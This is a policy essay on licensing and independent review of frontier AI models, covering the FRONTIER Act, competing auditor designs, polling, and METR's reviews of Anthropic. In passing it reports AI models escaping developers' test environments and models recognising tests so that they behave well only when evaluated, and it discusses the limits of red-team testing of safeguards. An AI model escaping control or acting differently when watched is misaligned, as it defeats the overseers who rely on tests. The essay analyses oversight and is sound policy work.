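Most Americans favour government review, though the size of the majority depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely voters, held on 10–11 June 2026. It found that 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Among voters under 35, only 50% preferred required review. Across eight questions, support for oversight ranged from 78%, when the alternative was no regulation, to 59% for federal national-security testing. The institute described this testing to respondents as letting "government experts test the most advanced AI models before release".

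Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, during the government's dispute with Anthropic. In it, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". The question did not cover how the risk would be found, which is the hardest part. When companies and the government disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 16% the companies, and 35% were unsure. The two parties' supporters hardly differed, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). But when the pollsters asked whom people trusted to judge the particular model in dispute, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Many people apparently have a view about who should decide but not about the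 decision itself, which is roughly what delegation requires.

People who have heard the opposing arguments also tend to support testing. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults, held from 30 July to 7 August 2025, that presented the best arguments on each side. Majorities found the case against regulation convincing, but 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test "before they can be put into use". The question was about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and banking, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

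Americans have less faith in the institutions that would do the reviewing. Labow cites a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast but only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reported that Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed trust theirs.

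Experts share many of these doubts. McClain and colleagues analysed 2024 Pew Research Center surveys in which 62% of the public and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much. But 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use, compared with 11% of the public. A panel of experts might therefore agree with the public that AI needs rules and still approve more models than the public would.

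For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". They interpreted this as a lack of opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership, ahead of the US government or private firms alone.

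### Assemblies chosen by lot

Pollsters don't ask how many ordinary deaths an epidemic death should count for, and few people could answer on the spot. A citizens' assembly gives people time to consider such questions. Its organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, let them question experts for several days, and ask them for a recommendation. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 18 members each, considered whether an AI system should be accurate or explainable when it could not be both. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical uses but gave explanations much more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Examiners who applied one technical standard to every use would miss that difference.

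Other assemblies have considered AI more broadly. In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data brought together 11 people to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Belgium convened a panel of 60 in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. These panels could only advise, and nobody elected their members. Organisers can also steer a panel by choosing its witnesses and briefing papers. An assembly couldn't meet for every new model, but it could advise Congress on the general limit that the examiners would then apply.

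### People outside the United States

A nurse in Nairobi whose hospital runs the same software as one in Ohio faces the same danger from Marlow's coding model, but cannot vote in American elections. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the people they could harm live everywhere. With AI, foreigners can also lose out when a government withholds the technology.

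In June 2026, a Commerce Department order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off all customers. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observed in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that users in allied countries could now lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wished. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month but did not discuss the order. RUSI contrasted the European Union, which sets out its powers to examine models in published law, with the United States, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models its voluntary review covers.

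Countries that cannot influence American decisions may look for other suppliers. RUSI reported that British companies were planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If American restrictions push more countries towards such models, American examiners will have less influence over the AI the world uses.

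Without licensing, Marlow's executives would make the decision, and the nurse would still have no vote. Kenya's government could ban the model at home, but it could not make an American company release one, and a ban would not stop a criminal abroad from using the model against a Kenyan hospital. An international licensing body could give Kenya a share in the decision. Sargent and colleagues found that Americans who attached more importance to monitoring AI tended to be more in favour of a multinational partnership. But the examiners of such a body would answer to many governments, so voters in any one country would have even less control over them than over a national agency.

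## Designs that keep expert review but divide the power

Some people accept that experts should examine frontier models but do not want any one body to hold a veto. They worry that an agency with the final say would attract lobbyists, that a minister could use the agency against a critic, and that a private auditor might be lenient with a paying client. They would divide the work so that those who test a model do not also write the standard or order the model off the market.

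A system that divides review among several experts still needs a rule for how many objections stop a release. Suppose three reviewers examine Marlow's coding model. Each catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If one objection is enough, they stop 99% of dangerous models but also 27% of safe ones. If all three must object, they stop almost no safe models but only 51% of dangerous ones. A majority vote beats a single reviewer on both counts, stopping 90% of dangerous models and about 3% of safe ones. But these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Three auditors who run the same published tests will tend to miss the same things, so the second and third would add little.

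### Three tiers of developer

The most detailed of these designs is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one co-sponsor pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

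The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan followed with a shorter bill on frontier safety.

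The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. It then sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and must tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
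- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the government.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

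If Marlow spends $400 million a year on development and its model is above the computing threshold, it counts as a large developer, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it. An auditor would check whether Marlow follows its own framework, but no IVO would check whether that framework is any good. King compares the auditor's job to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether it answers the question, and the IVO's job to the much slower work of judging the essay's argument. Federal rules would still set minimum requirements for every framework.

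Registration here is close to what Friedman meant by the word. Marlow may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a statement naming its owners and paid a fee, but the bill doesn't let officials reject a complete filing.

### What a licensed examiner does

To become an IVO, an organisation submits a plan for testing and assessing developers and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, grants the licence. Each very large developer then picks its own IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The review also covers models the developer uses only internally.

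The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the company and the government at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate over the wording. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. The company publishes a redacted version of the report.

The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model contributes in certain ways, such as helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An attack that took down one hospital might not qualify. The bill also does not settle how much an epidemic death should count, the question that divided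 the examiners of Marlow's drug model. Two honest IVOs could disagree in the same way, and a very large developer could hire the one whose view suited it better.

An IVO cannot block a model, but it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must revoke the IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue the IVO, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A hospital that lost only money could recover nothing from the IVO, but could still sue the developer under ordinary state law.

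### The Secretary's emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary does not need a referral from an IVO, and must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official's advice. The Act divides the work of examining models among many people, but it gives the veto to one member of the president's cabinet, with mostly procedural limits.

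Suppose the Secretary serves Marlow with a provisional order on 1 March, the day of its planned release. Normally the Secretary would first have to give Marlow notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. Marlow has until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary may choose a hearing officer to conduct it, but must show that adequate evidence supports the order and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. If there is no final order by 15 April, the provisional one lapses.

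A judge normally cannot review the case until there is a final order, which in this example takes 40 days. That is only slightly faster than the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court found too long in Chicago's film censorship process. The judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary instead let the provisional order lapse, the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, but Marlow could have lost an eighth of its model's 12-month commercial life without a court considering the evidence. Marlow could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional.

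Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking most of the reporting and auditing rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly protect developers from facing two government vetoes, the new one and the export controls of June 2026. But officials who restricted a model because of foreign access, without mentioning an imminent catastrophe, could argue that the export-control powers still applied.

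States would also lose some power. They could not impose new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, and their attorneys general could sue developers who broke the federal reporting rules. The override of state law is narrower than the one in the Great American AI Act, but it has no three-year limit.

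### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The bill doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a model's release. A very large developer could release a new model the day after an IVO report, without waiting for the next one. If the IVO later found a serious weakness that was not an imminent danger, it would recommend a fix and give the company its opinion of the company's response. The company would have to pass that opinion on to the government. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to adopt the fix, though federal rules under the Act might. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO approach, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

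Whether this is a defect depends on whether the reader worries more about false refusals or false approvals. Models are released unless the Secretary finds an emergency, which limits false refusals, but a model could pass from "adequate" to "imminent catastrophe" with nothing binding in between.

Critics have also pointed out that the bill barely creates the office that would run this system. The Under Secretary appears in a single line of the definitions, as an official whom the Secretary appoints without Senate confirmation. The bill provides no budget and no special authority to hire technical staff, and the fees cover only the cost of registration. Yet the office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then have to license IVOs and review incident reports. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for which the Great American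 AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year.

A weak office could delay the duty to hire an IVO, or prevent it from ever beginning if the office never licensed one. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on work. If the office took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed an IVO the next day, a company could wait about 18 months after the law passed.

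King supports the bill but found two gaps in its thresholds. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company with no sales would escape IVO review even if it had spent well over $10 billion. And officials can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. He would let either revenue or spending trigger the review and add a test based on what a model can do.

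Other specialists were enthusiastic too. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" but this one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act that month as still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

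### Private regulators that compete

The idea of licensing private examiners is older than the bill. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government would check results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

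This is a clever answer to Hayek's problem, because officials would only need to know whether a model had been safe, not how to make it safe. That works for frequent accidents, such as car crashes, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a careless private regulator oversees five companies, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. After ten years, there is a 60% chance that none of them has caused one. For a careful regulator, whose five companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the figure is 95%. The government often couldn't tell the two regulators apart until a catastrophe happened, so it would still have to examine their methods.

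Under Ball's framework for private governance, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could revoke a private body's licence for neglecting its job.

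Nobody in this system can stop a release, so a developer wrongly refused certification loses its legal protection but can still release its product. But if a criminal used Marlow's certified model to shut down the hospital's network, the hospital could no longer sue Marlow unless Marlow had behaved very badly. The incentive to join is also strongest for rich companies with a lot to lose in court. A careless startup with few assets would gain little from protection against a judgment it could never pay. The FRONTIER Act instead shields the examiner from lawsuits and leaves the developer open to them.

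In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate companies instead of individual models. A rule could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and could cover its security, its internal use of models and its safety procedures. This avoids disputes over whether an update counts as a new model, and it spares small firms. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a research environment in July 2026. The drawback is that a small company exempt from the rule can still make a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach, because an IVO would judge a company's whole safety system instead of approving each product.

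OpenAI's own framework, published in June 2026, provides for outside evaluation but does not let the evaluator block deployment. If the evaluator found that a model could break into hospital networks, OpenAI would still decide whether to release it. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, a finding of significant catastrophic risk would give a government agency grounds to act.

### Warner's bills and the White House Accord

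The Secure AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give experts at the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the bill with the White House's voluntary framework and points out that the bill would not require the government's approval or make a company fix what the NSA found. The agency would mainly gain time to warn others. If it discovered the hacking ability in Marlow's model, for instance, it could help hospitals repair their networks before 1 March.

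Another bill, from Senator Warner's office (2026), would set up an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. That definition could cover Marlow at any size, but someone would have to test a model, or make a good guess, to find out whether the law applied to it.

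Warner also sponsored a bill that would create an AI Safety Board and require 45 days of access before release, more than twice as long as under the Secure AI Act. On 29 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

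The bipartisan Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models would also place a duty of care on AI companies, Stan reported. Its passage was also in doubt. On the day Cruz objected, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

Also on 29 September, executives of the leading AI companies went to the White House to sign a voluntary accord with President Trump. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The White House later added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task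 force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for choosing their auditors.

The main designs answer the same four questions as follows.

| Design | Who judges | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO that the company picks | The company | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The company, first to the Secretary and then to a court |
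| Regulatory market | A private regulator that the company picks | The company | Depends on the regulator's licence | The company can change regulators |
| Ball's private governance | A private certifier that the company picks | The company | Only the company | The company can change certifiers or leave |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | The NSA | The government | Only the company | There is no ruling to appeal |
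| White House Accord | Auditors that the company hires | The company | Only the company | There is no ruling to appeal |

None of these designs lets the hospital appeal against a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the hospital could send the government a confidential report of a safety incident, but the Under Secretary would not have to read it.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In four of these five designs, the company chooses and pays the people who check it. King expects competition to improve their work, because no developer wants an examiner known to be slow or incompetent. He may be right, but a developer might also avoid an examiner known to be strict. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so an IVO might have just three clients, and losing one over a harsh report could cost it a third of its income.

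Bond ratings offer some evidence that who pays a reviewer affects its judgments. Until 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors, while its rival Moody's already charged bond issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to be generous was greatest.

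One remedy is for companies to pay into a common pool, from which a public body pays auditors that it assigns at random. The best test of this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories kept this system while others got randomly assigned auditors, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. The researchers also had some measurements repeated, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

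The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Smoke measurements are also easier to check than judgements about catastrophic risk. But a second auditor could repeat particular tests, such as a test of whether Marlow's safeguards stop a user from attacking a hospital network. The FRONTIER Act would already let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, though the office would need enough staff to use that power.

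There is less evidence from finance, because legislators have rarely tried this remedy there. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never set up the board.

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep choosing their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors. The board is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors who could face inspection with those who could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported weaknesses in its financial controls. These are indirect signs of quality, but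 they suggest that inspection helps even when the client still pays the auditor.

The threat of losing a licence is harder to rely on. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and only four large accounting firms remained. Later that year, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many commentators thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the number to three. An AI regulator with only two or three qualified IVOs would have the same reason to hesitate before revoking a licence.

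Accountants also depend on records made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but warned that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. It does not specifically require developers to record their safety decisions as they make them, so an auditor arriving after a release might have to rely on the company's recollection of why it went ahead.

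Pooled funding would make auditors less dependent on companies but more dependent on the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Officials who controlled the pool could send a friendly auditor to an ally and a hostile one to a critic. Assigning auditors by public lottery would prevent that, but the same officials would still decide which auditors could enter.

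## Whether expert review can identify and stop dangerous models

An auditor whom the company neither picks nor pays has less reason to hide a danger, but still has to find it. Review is worthwhile only if examiners can tell dangerous models from safe ones and get to see the dangerous ones, and supporters and opponents of licensing disagree about both conditions.

### What a test can show

Suppose examiners ask Marlow's coding model to break into a copy of a hospital network. Success would show that the model can do it, but failure could mean that it lacks the ability or that the examiners gave it the wrong tools or too little time. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so finding its upper limit takes a lot of experimenting. Evaluators also have to search hundreds of pages of output to check whether a model failed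 only because the question was faulty.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose examiners try 300 times to talk a model into attacking a hospital, and it refuses every time. They can be 95% confident only that it complies less than about once in 100 attempts. If the true rate is once in 10,000, the examiners would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures, yet criminals who made 100,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. Real attackers would probably do better, because they learn from each refusal. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

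Examiners can also lack tests that are hard enough. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, according to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its models scored so high that the tests could no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. An examiner who tested the model but not its filters would have missed the gap too.

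Tests are therefore much better at justifying a refusal than a clearance. They are better suited to a law that requires the agency to prove danger, as the *Freedman* safeguards would, than to one that requires Marlow to prove safety.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

No agency could examine every model in depth, so most proposals first select the models worth examining, usually by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

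But developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside the Act. The total also leaves out what happens after training. A model with the same training total can often do more when it works on a problem for hours than when it answers at once.

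Small specialised systems can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow systems like this one from their definition of a frontier model and would leave them to more targeted laws. They describe a computing threshold as only an initial way to find models that might be dangerous, and want later definitions to take account of better data and algorithms. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor basis for exempting small models from examination.

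### One false alarm and one good warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. The company declined to publish the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version first and larger ones in May and August. That August two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, which had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

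Judging by what followed, the nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was unnecessary. Few people lost much by waiting, though, and the delay gave researchers some time to study ways of detecting machine-written text. A permanent rule would have been worse. If Congress had required a licence for any model as capable as GPT-2, the law would now cover models that a hobbyist can train for less than $1,000.

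Warnings about hacking proved more accurate. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed unprecedented offensive cyber abilities among the dangers that future models might bring, and Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries in spring 2026 confirmed the warning. According to IFP, officials had heard such warnings for over a year but were still largely unprepared. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the model's release, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still did not have access to it.

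The Mythos case supports the claim that experts can recognize a danger in advance. It is weaker evidence for a licensing agency, because Anthropic's own staff found the ability in the model and the government was slow to act on the warning it had. These two cases also don't show how often expert warnings turn out to be right, because people remember the striking cases.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

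A licensing system would want an examiner to do roughly what METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did in May when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

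A later review by METR mattered more. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. METR read the private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate of a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

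The wording mattered because Anthropic has thresholds for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires the pace of progress to have doubled, plausibly because of AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

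The outsiders added information, but most of it came from the company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes, and regretted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

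That judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from published evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

Other reviews relied on less evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) got ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it redacted nothing. The Federation of American Scientists'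 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

Legislation could fix much of this. For instance, the FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to unredacted records, and a regulator could read evidence that the public cannot. But legislation cannot fix the limits of testing, because the company may not know what its model can do either.

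### Experts compared with everyone else

Licensing also assumes that experts judge AI better than other people do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked this against 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

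Some expert forecasts of AI progress were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the specialists at METR also did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic.

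This ranking gives some support for using expert examiners rather than a panel of good generalists. But company leaders, whom a licence would restrain, were among the least mistaken, which is awkward for supporters of licensing. Experts who underestimate the next model would set thresholds too high and schedule reviews too late, which is a difficulty for opponents, who expect examiners to be too cautious. The same official could make both mistakes, first failing to foresee a danger and then refusing everything once it had arrived.

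Todd scored forecasts of what AI would be able to do, but an examiner also has to judge what harm will follow, which is a different skill. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated the models but correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. OpenAI understood GPT-2's abilities well and still misjudged what people would do with them.

### CAISI's money, staff and record

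CAISI, the most obvious candidate for federal examiner, has about $15 million a year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

IFP estimated that a limited CAISI, able to run basic evaluations, would need $26 million a year, and one equipped for everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, in a budget it prepared before Mythos Preview came out. Sexton wanted at least $100 million, the figure in the draft Great American AI Act. By the same calculation, that would pay for about 285 people. CAISI's British counterpart already has about eight times CAISI's basic $10 million, according to ABC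 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though further steps would be needed before the money could be spent.

More money would not stop the turnover among CAISI's directors. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asked Congress to increase the centre's budget and to protect its mission from political turnover.

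In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI's testers early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and they found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the 2026 dispute over Fable 5 began with a tip from another company, not a CAISI test. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. Without them, outsiders cannot count how many problems it has caught or missed.

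The centre can get help building tests. In October, Scale AI published a test for chemistry risks, its first through a partnership with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government staff would still have to run such tests on every new model, often enough to keep up with developers.

### Models that never reach the examiners

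A licensing law can cover open-weight models from American developers, but examiners would find them harder to assess. They would have to consider both the model and the ways others might modify it, and they would have only one chance, before the weights are released.

Congress has little power over foreign developers. It could bar a Chinese company from offering its model in the United States and punish American firms that host it. But a criminal could still download the weights abroad and use them to attack an American hospital from there.

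Companies also use models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz notes that, looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could argue that its rate of progress has hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times. In informal polls in October, staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

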